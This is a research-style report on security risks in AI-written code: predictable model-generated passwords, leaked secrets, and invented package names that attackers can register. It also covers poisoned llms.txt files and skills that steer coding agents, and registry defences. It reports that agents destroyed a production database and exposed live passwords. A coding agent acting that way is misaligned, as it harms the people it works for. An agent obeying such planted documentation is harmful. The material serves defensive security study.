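When a coding agent outputs a secret it has recalled or copied, it leaks that secret and harms its owner, however strong the secret is. Placeholders and invented secrets don't expose any existing secret, so they harm only programs that rely on them. A placeholder that nobody replaces is as bad as an invented secret.

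If a model makes up a key for an existing outside service, the service rejects it and the developer notices. Invented values are dangerous when the program itself checks them, as with the password of a new database, because any value works.

### What counts of leaked secrets leave out

GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, found them in 3.2% of the public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) that developers made with Claude Code, against 1.5% of all public commits in 2025. The count covers publicly exposed secrets of any origin and does not show whether anyone could have guessed them. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool for the whole gap, because developers decide what to commit.

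Secrets in AI conversations can also come from the user. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) analysed the keys and other secrets in users' prompts from real ChatGPT conversations dated April 2023 to May 2024.

Models can also recall secrets. In *Leaking LoRa* (2025), researchers trained a model on 200 passwords and recovered 37 of them, generally the simpler ones. Because the researchers put the passwords in the training data on purpose, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary code contains a stranger's password.

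### How predictable made-up passwords are

An attacker who sends a model a similar request may get the same password, because the model favours some strings over others. *Vibe Password Generation*, published by the security company Irregular in February 2026, measured the effect by asking three models for a password 50 times each, in separate conversations.

The usual measure of a password's strength is its entropy. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs when all values are equally likely. A random character from a set of 70 has about 6.13 bits, so 16 of them have about 98.

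| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct passwords in 50 answers | 30 | 49 | 50 |
| Times the most common one appeared | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated entropy | 27 bits | 20 bits | not estimated |
| Entropy if truly random | 98 bits | over 120 bits | not estimated |

GPT-5.2 often offered several passwords at once, and the table counts only the first in each answer. The counts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini come from the passwords that Irregular published. A random generator would practically never repeat a password in a sample of 50.

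The entropy estimates are rough. They make Claude Opus 4.6 look stronger than GPT-5.2, although it repeated itself far more, because Irregular used a different method for each of the two models. For Opus, it measured how often each character appeared at each position and added up the results. This overstates the entropy because it ignores how each character depends on the ones before it. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the model's own probabilities for one password. It could see only the five most likely options at each step and treated the rest as one, which makes the estimate too low.

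Entropy is also the wrong measure when one value is so common. A single guess would have matched 36% of the Opus passwords, although a password with 27 bits of entropy should take up to 134 million guesses. With only 50 runs, the true share could be from about 24% to 50%. Limiting login attempts, which normally protects a weak password quite well, would not stop an attacker who needs one guess.

That 36% applies only to the request "Please generate a password" sent without any other context. An agent that needs a database password in the middle of a long job has a different context, so it would probably produce other values. An attacker would have to guess the context too, or try many likely values.

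Raising the temperature did not help much. Irregular ran its main test at 0.7. At 0, the most common password came up in all ten attempts, and at 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, it still came up in two of ten.

GitGuardian repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of the Claude Opus 4.6 passwords were distinct, the lowest share of any model. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but their passwords still followed patterns, and one six-character fragment appeared in 6% of GPT-5.2's. A different fragment appeared in 96% of Llama 3.3 70B's passwords. Models from several companies shared some fragments, as they do some invented package names, so an attacker would not need to know exactly which model wrote the code.

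Ordinary password strength checkers miss this because they look at length and the mix of characters. Irregular found that several, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rated a password generated by Claude at around 100 bits of entropy.

### When agents make up passwords

A coding agent can avoid the problem with one command, since every common operating system has a secure random generator. Irregular tested several agents and found that they often did not use it. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually wrote the password itself. With Opus 4.6 it usually ran a proper generator, but changing "generate" to "suggest" in the request made it write the password itself again. Gemini CLI behaved similarly.

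How an agent chose a password is harder to notice when the user never asked for one. Some agents often generated a random password when asked for a "secure" database server, but could invent one when asked for a server and then a root user. Irregular gives examples but no counts, so the rate is unknown, and the newest models may do better.

To estimate how common such passwords are in public code, GitGuardian used its 8,000 samples to build statistical models of how each AI model orders characters, then compared them with 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. About 28,000, or 0.08%, looked AI-generated. At least 1,800 environment files (where programs keep their settings) contained one, and others were in server setup files.

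The estimate could be too high or too low. GitGuardian set strict thresholds, but if its method wrongly flagged even one ordinary password in 1,200, errors alone would account for all 28,000. The method also looked for random-seeming strings, so it would miss simple words, which models also use as secrets. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread, which seems a fair reading of the data so far. Of the roughly 8,700 commits with a password attributed to Anthropic's models, 41 named Claude as co-author, so at least some of these passwords probably came from an agent rather than from a person who had asked a chatbot for one.

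### Default secrets in generated web applications

Models also reuse simpler values. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes 20,656 web applications that the security company generated with models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts asked for production-ready applications, and nobody edited the results. The same obvious default secret appeared in 1,182 of them (5.7%). Each model had its own set of frequently repeated secrets, and pairs of default usernames and passwords also recurred.

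The most serious case is the signing key. After a user logs in, many websites give the browser a token, a short text recording who the user is and what they may do. The site signs the token with a secret key and trusts any token with a valid signature. Anyone who guesses the key can sign a token that identifies them as an administrator. Invicti demonstrated this on a restaurant-ordering application written by GPT-5. The application's signing key was the value that GPT-5 used most often.

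Invicti attributes the repetition to training data full of example code with hardcoded secrets. If so, these values are closer to recalled placeholders than to new inventions. Invicti's later guide to securing such applications mentions a recurring signing key that contains an instruction to change it in production, but the key still works if the developer leaves it unchanged.

The 5.7% is not a rate of exploitable websites, because Invicti counted the string wherever it appeared, never deployed the applications, and checked only a few dozen by hand. Some developers would have replaced the value, but many people who build software entirely by prompting do not read the code and are the least likely to notice it.

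### Other configuration values

Unsafe settings are more common than invented ones. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), information exposure accounted for 381 of the weaknesses found (38.3%). Nearly all of these came from debug mode, which reveals a program's internal details to help developers, or from detailed error reports shown to users. Debug mode is a real setting, but the model gave it a value that suits a tutorial rather than a public website.

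METR, which evaluates AI models, had a related incident in March 2026. A researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. According to METR (2026), the AI-written application had a "fail-open" flaw: it let people in when its login check was not working, and it switched the check off without warning. METR does not say what triggered the flaw, so an invented setting may have played no part. The server was open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and used the key for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

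Invented settings can fail silently, like the invented options that some libraries ignore. A program that reads its configuration from environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to it) looks up only the names it knows, so if a model invents the name of the variable that turns on encryption, the program starts normally without encryption. Some programs reject unknown names in a configuration file, which is much safer. There seems to be no published count of how often models invent settings.

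Invented identifiers can also create security risks. Amazon's storage buckets have traditionally shared one set of names across all customers, so an outsider could claim a bucket name that a model had invented and receive whatever the program uploads. Attackers cannot choose their own account numbers, so an invented account number in an access rule is less useful to them, but it could accidentally give a stranger access. These risks are inferred from how the services work, and nobody seems to have measured them.

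### Missing values and guessing

An agent that lacks a value can stop and ask, or it can guess. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing files or sending emails. One task in each pair was complete. The other had one of eight kinds of defect, such as missing information, that should have made the agent refuse or ask. An agent that guessed the missing information failed the task. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models did so in fewer than half.

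The score covers all eight kinds of defect and also counts failures on the complete tasks, so it does not measure how often agents guess. The tasks also were not programming tasks. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that agents reliably stop when they lack a value.

In the incidents on record, agents with a credential problem seem to have used or exposed real secrets. According to ITPro, the founder of the startup PocketOS said in April 2026 that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a mismatched credential during routine work in a test environment. While trying to fix the problem, the agent used an API token to delete the company's production database and its backups in a single request. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the machine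 instead, and exposed live passwords. An agent with broad access may have little reason to invent a credential when it can find a working one. No published incident seems to involve an attacker guessing a secret that an agent had made up.

### Remedies

The direct remedy is to create every secret with a proper random generator. Irregular recommends that companies build this into their agents, and treats a note in a project's instruction file as a weaker backup. If the agent prints the generated password and reads it, the password enters the conversation, passes through the model provider's servers and may end up in a log file. It is better for the command to write the secret directly to where the program needs it.

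That place should usually be a secret store, a service that keeps passwords and keys outside the code and gives them to the program when it runs. The code then contains only a reference, which protects against both copied and invented secrets. However, if the agent invents a password and puts it in the store, the password is no stronger than it would be in the code.

Programs can also refuse to start when a secret is missing or matches a known default, which turns an unnoticed weakness into an error that somebody has to deal with. Generated code often falls back on a default instead. In one of Irregular's examples, the program looked for an API key in its environment and, if it found none, used a key that the model had written into the code. Removing such fallbacks is simple and probably prevents more harm than any list of bad values, because a list cannot include a password that a model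 produces only once. An agent may still respond to the error by making up a value that gets the program running. A program can avoid this by generating its own random secret the first time it starts.

Irregular advises security teams to find and replace any password in existing code that a model may have written. Scanners help only partly. *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that GitHub's older method struggled with ordinary passwords because they have no fixed format, so GitHub now uses a language model to judge a possible secret from its location and use. Such a tool can find a password but does not measure how easily someone could guess it. Invicti's scanner tests websites for the default keys and logins that models often generate, which catches the simple values but not the random-looking ones.

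## What has happened to invented names on public registries

Package registries are public, so outsiders can see whether anyone has claimed an invented name, when, and roughly how many downloads followed. Researchers have claimed several such names to keep attackers from getting them or to see who would install them. Malicious packages have also appeared under names that models suggest, but it is much harder to tell whether a model played any part in those cases.

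### Names that researchers claimed

The best-known case is "huggingface-cli". This is the name of a command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the tool comes in a package called "huggingface_hub". Lanyado noticed that models often generated instructions to install a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist, and he uploaded an empty package under that name. In March 2024 he reported more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. He also found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories, including Alibaba, which listed it in the installation instructions for a research project.

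Lanyado uploaded a second package with a meaningless name that nobody would install on purpose, and used its downloads to estimate how many of the first package's downloads came from automated scanners. This doesn't show why the other downloads happened. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a short news report on the experiment, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, without explaining the difference. It also notes that the downloads could have come from generated code, bad advice on message boards or users' own mistakes. Someone who knows the tool by its command could easily guess the package name wrong without a model's help.

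The origin of the name is clearer in a case from January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen (2026) of the security company Aikido reports that 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to run "react-codeshift", an npm package that nobody had ever published. The name blends two real tools for rewriting code automatically, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod". Eriksen claimed it with an empty package on 14 January.

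Eriksen traced the name to one change to a repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review, and at least two of them included the command. Other users then copied the repository, about 100 of them without moving the file. One user put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was popular.

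This copying makes an attacker's job easier because the victim's model no longer has to invent the same name. Every agent that loads the skill reads the name there, so a single mistake by one model is enough.

The command in the skills used npx, a tool that comes with npm and can fetch and run a package in one step. Before fetching a new package, npx asks for approval, but it shows only the package's name and version, not who published it or when. Eriksen's package had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four a day over the next five. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, which is plausible because downloads of his other placeholder packages usually fell to zero after the first day. But there were only 12 later downloads, and a few people trying the command after reading the skill could have produced the same count.

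Some people register plausible names as a precaution. PyPI's *mcp-verify* page describes the package as a defensive registration for visitors a model may have sent there by mistake, and directs them to a security guide. It also says that packages of this kind try to clean up the agent's environment. The publisher may well be sincere, but visitors have only the publisher's word for what the code does, and an attacker could write the same description.

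### What a download count can show

Security scanners and mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of the registry, automatically download every new version of an npm package. Eriksen puts this at 60 to 100 downloads per version, and *Download pumping*, by the security company Tenable, puts it at 100 to 150. Tenable's test packages, which nobody had any reason to use, averaged 136 downloads per version when only the version number changed and 158 when an install script changed each time. Tenable also pushed a test package to 17,000 downloads in about an hour by sending requests from an ordinary office laptop. A total in the low hundreds is therefore weak evidence of real use, and a large total is easy to fake.

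Large download counts for the researchers' placeholders probably reflect real installations, because nobody had a reason to fake them. The largest set comes from *npx Confusion* (Eriksen, 2026), a related project on commands in documentation and code that refer to unpublished packages. Eriksen claimed 14 such names in July 2025 and had 128 by late January 2026, with a combined 121,539 downloads over that period. The table shows six of the names.

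| Claimed name | GitHub search results for the name | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| openapi-generator-cli | 650 | 48,356 |
| cucumber-js | 856 | 32,110 |
| depcruise | 836 | 15,637 |
| styleguidist | 286 | 805 |
| mikro-orm-esm | 80 | 314 |
| git-scripts-pre-push | 133 | 93 |

The first three names account for 79% of all downloads. Eriksen lists 14 packages individually, with about 108,000 downloads in total. The other 114 had about 13,400, an average of 117 each, which is roughly what scanners and mirrors would produce. His busiest day, 16 January 2026, had 4,236 downloads, but he claimed most of the packages that month, so first visits by scanners may explain much of the peak.

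The top three counts are far above the noise and show that many machines ran commands that fetched a stranger's package. People can easily make this mistake themselves, because "cucumber-js" is the real name of a command supplied by the package "@cucumber/cucumber". The command works for anyone who already has that package installed, but on other machines npx looks for a package named after the command. Models that learned from the same documentation may repeat the error, but the download counts can't separate those cases from the rest.

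The number of places where a wrong name appears is also a poor guide to how many people install it. The name "styleguidist" appeared in 246 npm packages, about nine times as many as "cucumber-js", but was downloaded about a fortieth as often. The name "react-codeshift" appeared in 237 repositories but had only a handful of downloads a day.

The number of downloads can also differ from the number of victims. An automated build system may fetch the same package every time it runs, so one careless project can produce hundreds of downloads. Conversely, a company that keeps its own copies of packages may download a malicious one once and install it on many machines.

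### Malicious packages with plausible names

Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, also from Aikido, gives the npm package "unused-imports" as a possible slopsquatting attack. The real package is "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", an add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. According to Durnas, "unused-imports" was malicious, and npm has since put it under a security hold, taking over the name and replacing the contents with a placeholder. In early February 2026 the name still had 233 downloads a week. If the hold was already in place, those downloads fetched only the placeholder.

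A model or a person could easily drop the prefix and suggest the short name. ESLint's configuration files let users leave out "eslint-plugin-" when they refer to an add-on, so many developers know this one as "unused-imports". Durnas says that Aikido cannot prove what the attackers intended. The case is good evidence that installing a package by a shortened name can be dangerous, but weak evidence that the attackers had models in mind.

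In the notes to an episode of its show, OpenSourceMalware, a project that tracks malicious packages, cites an npm package as an example of how attackers use names that models invent. It says the package was still available after 168,000 downloads, even though someone had reported it. The notes give no evidence that a model produced the name before the package existed, as slopsquatting requires. The download count isn't evidence of this either, since the publisher could have inflated it.

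The same difficulty affects the registrations of invented web domains that Unit 42 reported. A company or registry could settle the question with logs showing that a model gave a user the name before anyone had registered it, and that the user then installed the package, but such logs are almost never public.

### Unclaimed names in files written for agents

Agents also get names from the documentation they read. A growing number of websites publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for language models and links to its most useful pages. Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI proposed the format in September 2024 (rud.is, 2026). A companion file, llms-full.txt, contains the full text of the linked pages.

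In August 2026, researchers reported that some of these files refer to package or domain names that nobody has registered. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, they examined 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 of the files. On 120 of the domains, about 2%, at least one file referred to an unregistered name.

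The researchers registered some of these names and published packages that contacted their server when installed. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it in less than an hour, and "a few dozen more" contacts followed. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes these as dozens of other organisations, while TechRadar's wording could mean either organisations or single machines. Both articles report that the affected tools included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

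These contacts are better evidence than a download count, because a package can contact a server only after something has run its code, and mirrors don't run the packages they copy. Some security scanners do run packages in isolation, which could explain some of the contacts. Neither news report gives the number of names the researchers registered, so the chance that a given unclaimed name would draw a contact is unknown.

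In this study, the agent followed documentation that gave the wrong name. TechRadar lists human error, copying mistakes, renamed or abandoned packages, and model-written documentation as possible causes. Nobody has published a breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the 120 cases began with an invented name, but the danger to the agent's user is the same either way. The agent's behavior fits the earlier finding in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that agents almost always used an untrusted registry when a project's documentation pointed to one.

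It is reasonable for an agent to trust a company's own documentation, and a careful user might do the same. Checking the documentation is therefore mainly the company's job, because it can find nonexistent package names in its own files far more easily than its readers can.

### How often anyone registers an invented name

The most systematic evidence comes from Churilov, who checked whether the 2,282 distinct names that the five models in his study invented in April 2026 had since been registered. By 7 November, 25 (1.1%) were registered, 22 on PyPI and three on npm.

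An accident also let him test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. On 29 April he sent a list of the names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, intending to keep it private for a while. The next day he committed the list to his public repository by mistake, and an open archive stored a copy. He noticed on 23 July and deleted the file from the current version in August, but it remained in the repository's history and in the archive until 7 November. Another user's copy of the repository still contains it. Early versions of his paper had also printed some of the names in May and June.

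This gave him one group of published names and a much larger group that had never been public. He wrote down the groups and the main test before checking the registries, so that he could not later choose a comparison to suit the results. The plan was in a private repository on his own computer, so the evidence for its date is his own record. He also logged 20 later changes, 13 of them made before the first check.

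| Names | Number | Registered by 7 November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| of these, printed in the paper | 13 | 1 | 7.7% |
| of these, only in the leaked list | 91 | 0 | 0% |
| Never published | 2,178 | 24 | 1.1% |

All five models had invented every published name, but most of the unpublished names came from only one or a few models. For his main test, Churilov therefore used only unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, and compared names of similar length and frequency. In this test, none of the 87 published names was registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

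The study is too small to show that publication has no effect. Churilov calculates that, if 1% of names would be registered anyway, he would probably have detected an effect only if publication raised the share to about 10.5%. The confidence interval for his main test excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but the interval for the comparison with all unpublished names includes increases of up to 4.2 points, which would make published names about five times as likely to be registered. A very large effect is unlikely, but the study would probably have missed a doubling or tripling.

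Two features of the accident may also have hidden an effect. First, few people seem to have seen the list, since the archive recorded only 20 downloads. The only published name that somebody registered was also one of the 13 printed in the paper, which more people presumably read, though one case is weak evidence. Second, reviews by PyPI's security team and Socket suggest that outsiders could claim only about half of the published names, and nobody has checked the unpublished ones in the same way.

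The experiment also doesn't test whether a model's inventing a name makes registration more likely, only whether publishing the invented name does. Ordinary developers register thousands of sensible names for their own projects, and may have registered some of the 25. Testing the effect of invention would require a comparison with equally plausible unused names that no model suggests, and nobody seems to have tried this.

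The contents of the 25 packages don't settle it either. One was on npm, which has since replaced it with a security placeholder. A malicious-package record for it appeared after Churilov's test, so somebody had published malware under that name. Another was empty, and its publisher called it a name reservation. The only package whose name was published was also empty, with no code or install scripts. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so more than one of the packages could contain malware.

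The 1% rate covers only about six months and only names that were free when the models produced them. More will presumably be registered over time. The median delay among the unpublished names was 89 days, and the longest was 153, close to the end of the period.

### Names that had already hosted malware

Churilov also found at least 23 names in the models' answers that had belonged to malicious packages before his test. Thirteen were npm names that already had a security placeholder. The other ten were PyPI names with malicious-package records from before 2026, and their packages are no longer on the registry. He found 15 more npm names whose packages had been withdrawn, and two of those names also had malicious-package records.

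He calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, because models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware. The 13 npm names are less of a concern, since npm now holds them and an outsider cannot easily take them over. Whether an outsider could claim the PyPI names depends on PyPI's rules, and the paper doesn't cover this. The finding probably matters more as a sign of past risk, since anyone who followed the same suggestion while the malicious packages were available would have installed them. It is unclear whether the models of that time gave the same names, because all the models he tested except Gemini 2.5 Pro are from October 2025 or later.

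The reason the names overlap is also unclear. An attacker may have taken a name from a model's output, or may have picked a likely mistake, as typosquatters have done for years. Or the model may have learned the name from training text that mentions the malicious package, in which case it recalled the name rather than inventing it.

A malicious-package record does not always mean an attack, either. Churilov took the records from OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software. OpenSourceMalware says that between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 came from bug-bounty researchers. One example is the package in OSV's *MAL-2024-10727* (2024), whose name closely resembled that of a real Hugging Face library. It sent its author the computer's name, the username and a file path, but OSV classifies it as probable security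 testing and reports that it had no other purpose. Some of the 23 names may have a similar history, and so may the one with malware from after April.

### Why victims are hard to count

There is strong evidence for each step of the attack on its own. Models invent names, and agents and people install packages under wrong names, as Lanyado's and Eriksen's placeholder packages show. The callbacks in the llms.txt study show that the code can then run inside large companies. At least one name invented by models later belonged to a package with a malware record. But no public report seems to trace a single case from a model's answer, through a malicious package, to a person or company that was harmed.

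This is only weak evidence that such victims are rare. A developer who installs a wrong package may never notice, especially if it does its damage during installation and the program still works. Someone who does notice the malicious package has little reason to search old conversations for the source of its name. With an agent, the name may appear only in a log that nobody keeps. A company that finds out has no particular incentive to publish it.

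There are also reasons to think the number is small so far. About 1% of invented names were registered in six months, and some of those registrations were harmless. Tenable says the security community typically detects malicious packages within a couple of days, which leaves little time for a victim to request one by name. Attackers can also reach more people by other methods, such as taking over the account of a popular package's maintainer, without waiting for a model to make a mistake.

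### Campaigns that promote real malicious packages

Attackers can also reverse the order of slopsquatting by publishing a malicious package or service under a name they choose, then trying to get people and models to recommend it. The model does not invent the name, so checking whether it exists would not catch the attack.

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which ChatGPT wrote a fake cryptocurrency API into a user's script. That case is better documented than any slopsquatting attack because it has a named mechanism and a victim.

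Attackers can also make a malicious package look established. Tenable reports that the publishers of the npm package "ambar-src" uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours. Three days later, when the package already had more than 30,000 downloads, they added a version with malicious code. They uploaded 724 versions in all, which drew about 50,000 downloads. That is about 69 per version, so scanners and mirrors alone could account for nearly all of them. Tenable does not say that the campaign was aimed at models, and developers were probably the main target. But an agent that chooses packages by download counts or release histories would be as easy to mislead.

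A skill can also steer a model directly towards a package that the attacker has chosen, as Liu, Hsu and colleagues showed in their laboratory test. This gives the attacker more control than slopsquatting, which depends on guessing which name a model will produce. It also takes more work, because the attacker has to write convincing documentation, build up a false history or get a skill into circulation.

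Web search prevents most wrong repository addresses, but it helps much less against a package that an attacker has promoted, because the search may lead straight to pages the attacker wrote.

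## Defences in the registry and at installation

A registry can prevent anyone from registering an invented name, and an installer can block suspicious packages. Either measure can stop an attack even after a model has invented a package name. However, registries and installers adopted most of their current defences to stop typosquatting and takeovers of real packages, so these defences work unevenly against slopsquatting.

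### Names that registries refuse

PyPI and npm both check a new package name before accepting it. PyPI first normalises the name by ignoring case and treating hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character, so an outsider cannot claim a name that differs from an existing one only in these ways. It also rejects names that look almost identical to an existing one, such as those with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. npm rejects a new name if it matches an existing one once punctuation is removed from both. These rules rarely inconvenience honest developers, since few want a name that users would confuse with someone else's.

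PyPI also has a list of prohibited names that nobody may register. Blocking an invented name this way is the most direct defence, because any command to install it then fails, however often models repeat the name. But the list can include only names that somebody has identified, and models invent too many to block them all. Many would also be good names for future projects. Blocking only the names that models repeat most, such as the 104 that all five of Churilov's models invented, would be more practical.

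npm, unlike PyPI, also lets a package name begin with a scope, a prefix under which only the account or organisation that owns it can publish. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a package in the scope of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. That scope already held 170 packages, and outsiders cannot add to it, so an install command with the invented name fails. If the model also invents the scope, an outsider may be able to claim it and publish the package.

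### How many shared names outsiders could claim

The best evidence of how far these rules reach comes from the list of shared names that Churilov sent to PyPI's security team and Socket in April 2026. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names then on the list. The other six were the four names in Ember's scope, one published package and one security placeholder.

Churilov reported 109 PyPI names, but his stored data contain 121. PyPI's team replied that its prohibited names and normalisation rules left 41 names available, so outsiders could not have claimed about 62% of the names by the first count, or 66% by the second. A few of the unavailable names already belonged to real packages. PyPI did not say which rule excluded which name, so it is unclear how much the prohibited list contributes.

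PyPI therefore blocked about two thirds of the invented names in its sample, while two thirds of the npm names were open to registration. The npm sample is small, and PyPI's rules may block a smaller share of less common invented names. This is because PyPI is more likely to have already noticed a name that every leading model suggests, and many of these shared names are close to real ones.

Churilov's later corrections shortened the list to 104 names, and he did not re-estimate how many were available. Outsiders could have registered at most 53 of the 104, if all 41 of the available PyPI names stayed on the list.

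Researchers also need somewhere to report such names. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and that its support site sent reports about the registry to a bug-bounty programme that did not suit his. He turned instead to Socket, which could assess the names but cannot block them on npm.

### Why similarity checks miss new names

A registry can also compare a new name with those of popular packages and reject or review close matches. This works better against typosquatting, which relies on resemblance to a popular name, than against slopsquatting, where the name may not resemble that of any single package. The next table shows how close the shared names in Churilov's data are to those of registered packages.

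| | One edit from a registered package | Further away | In an owned npm scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI names | 49 | 39 | 0 | 88 |
| npm names | 5 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| Mentions by the five models | 1,571 | 980 | 148 | 2,699 |

If registries rejected every new name within one edit of an existing package, they would block 54 of these names and leave 46 that no scope protects. Neither registry could apply this rule, because both have so many packages that ordinary developers would constantly have names rejected. Comparing new names only with popular packages is workable, but would block fewer than 54.

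Counting edits also misses names that blend two real package names, though people see the resemblance at once. "React-codeshift", the blend that Eriksen claimed, is six edits from "jscodeshift" and five from "react-codemod". A check loose enough to catch it would also flag an enormous number of legitimate packages.

### Removing malicious packages

PyPI and npm both depend heavily on finding malicious packages after publication. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspicious project, which blocks installation while they investigate. On npm, security placeholders keep attackers from reclaiming the names of removed packages, but an agent that requests one of those names gets an empty package and no error.

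npm does not need a placeholder if attackers have published a bad version of a legitimate package. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, about an attack on Red Hat's npm packages, explains that only the bad versions disappeared, and that requests for them now return a "not found" error.

Many of npm's changes in 2026 address takeovers of this kind. According to InfoQ (2026), npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. Maintainers can also stage a new version, which then waits for their approval. They can approve it only after a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). These measures protect a package's owner from intruders but do much less against a slopsquatter, who owns the package and can publish it without staging it.

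### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

Some tools look up a package in the registry before they install it and warn the user if it is missing. This adds little protection, because installing a missing package would fail anyway, and the check passes both squatted names and legitimate packages that do something other than what the agent expected.

A correct import line can lead an agent to install the wrong package. Programs import "tabula-py", the tool for PDF tables, as "tabula". If an agent copies that name into an install command, it gets an old, unrelated package called "tabula", and a registry lookup doesn't catch the mistake because that package exists.

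*Names Can Hurt* suggests that invented package names often exist in the registry. Of the 179 package mentions its detector flagged as invented, 90 were names that exist on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have passed them. The paper describes these as squats or low-quality lookalikes, which is probably too broad. Six of the names ("pil", "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage") are the correct import names of well-known projects, and they account for 54 of the 90 mentions. The detector reads import lines as well as install commands, so the models may well have written correct code in many of these cases.

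The warning is still useful to anyone about to install a package with one of these names. A name can be correct in an import line but wrong in an install command, so a check works best at installation.

### Two detectors for packages that exist

To catch a wrong package that exists, a detector has to look for signs other than a missing name. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* starts with a PyPI lookup. If the name is missing, it checks a list of 24 known import names and reports the package as invented if the name is not there either. If the package exists, a classifier scores it on ten features. Eight describe the name, such as its length, whether it contains words like "super" or "magic", and how close it is to any of 15,000 popular package names. The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the package's PyPI data include a GitHub link.

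The detector consults the registry before the list of import names. Otherwise, an attacker could register a package under one of those names and bypass the classifier.

The paper measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad packages caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The classifier averaged 0.98, but each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented packages. A hand-written rule that flags any package with no listed maintainer or no GitHub link averaged 0.99, so the classifier's other eight features add nothing measurable. The rule's two features are weak because PyPI's public data rarely include maintainers, so the count is often zero for legitimate projects, and an attacker can add a GitHub link to any package. The paper does not test the detector against attackers who fake this information.

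The paper gives no false-alarm rate either, but it warns that new legitimate packages will look suspicious for months. The development history also suggests that false alarms are a large problem. The detector was part of an agent that asked the model again whenever the detector flagged a name, and gave up after the second attempt. The first version gave up on 79% of its prompts, partly because it mistook ordinary words in the model's explanations for packages. Fixing this cut the share to 57%, and the list of import names and a software update brought it down to about 29%. Most of the fall from 79% to 29% seems to come from the detector making fewer mistakes, and little from the models inventing fewer names, although the paper presents all of it as the benefit of the detector.

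The final version rarely interfered with ordinary work. It gave up on none of the 20 data-engineering prompts, 5% of the security and server-administration prompts, and 73% of the prompts in the group designed most strongly to draw out invented names.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* describes a detector that reports a probability, so users can choose how suspicious a package must be before they block it. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. An existing package less than 180 days old starts at 40% if it has had only one release, 30% if its author field is empty, and 25% if its description is missing or a single word. If several of these apply, the detector uses the highest.

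The values for existing packages are the researchers' own estimates, which they expect users to correct over time. The 30% is the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 7, which is worth ten imaginary observations. After s confirmed catches and f false alarms, the value becomes

(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

Twenty false alarms with no catch would therefore lower it from 30% to 10%.

The team tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. The next table compares the registry lookup alone with the full detector, using counts calculated from the paper's rates.

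| | Registry lookup only | Lookup plus age, author and description |
|---|---|---|
| Samples flagged | 225 | 235 |
| Correct flags | 215 | 215 |
| False alarms | 10 | 20 |
| Samples with an invented name missed | 29 | 29 |
| Precision (share of flags that were correct) | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| Recall (share of inventions caught) | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The extra signs doubled the false alarms and caught nothing more. But the test could not have shown a benefit, because it counted every package on PyPI as genuine. All ten extra flags were for two real packages that the questions had mentioned by name. The researchers make no accusation against either and think both may be legitimate new projects. These flags had a probability of only 30%, so a user who blocks packages above 50% would not have blocked either one.

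The team found no invented packages in the 1,134 samples from ordinary programming tasks after accounting for import names. A detector like this would rarely flag anything in routine work. It would flag packages when a developer asks for something new or obscure, which is also when a user is least able to tell a false alarm from a real one.

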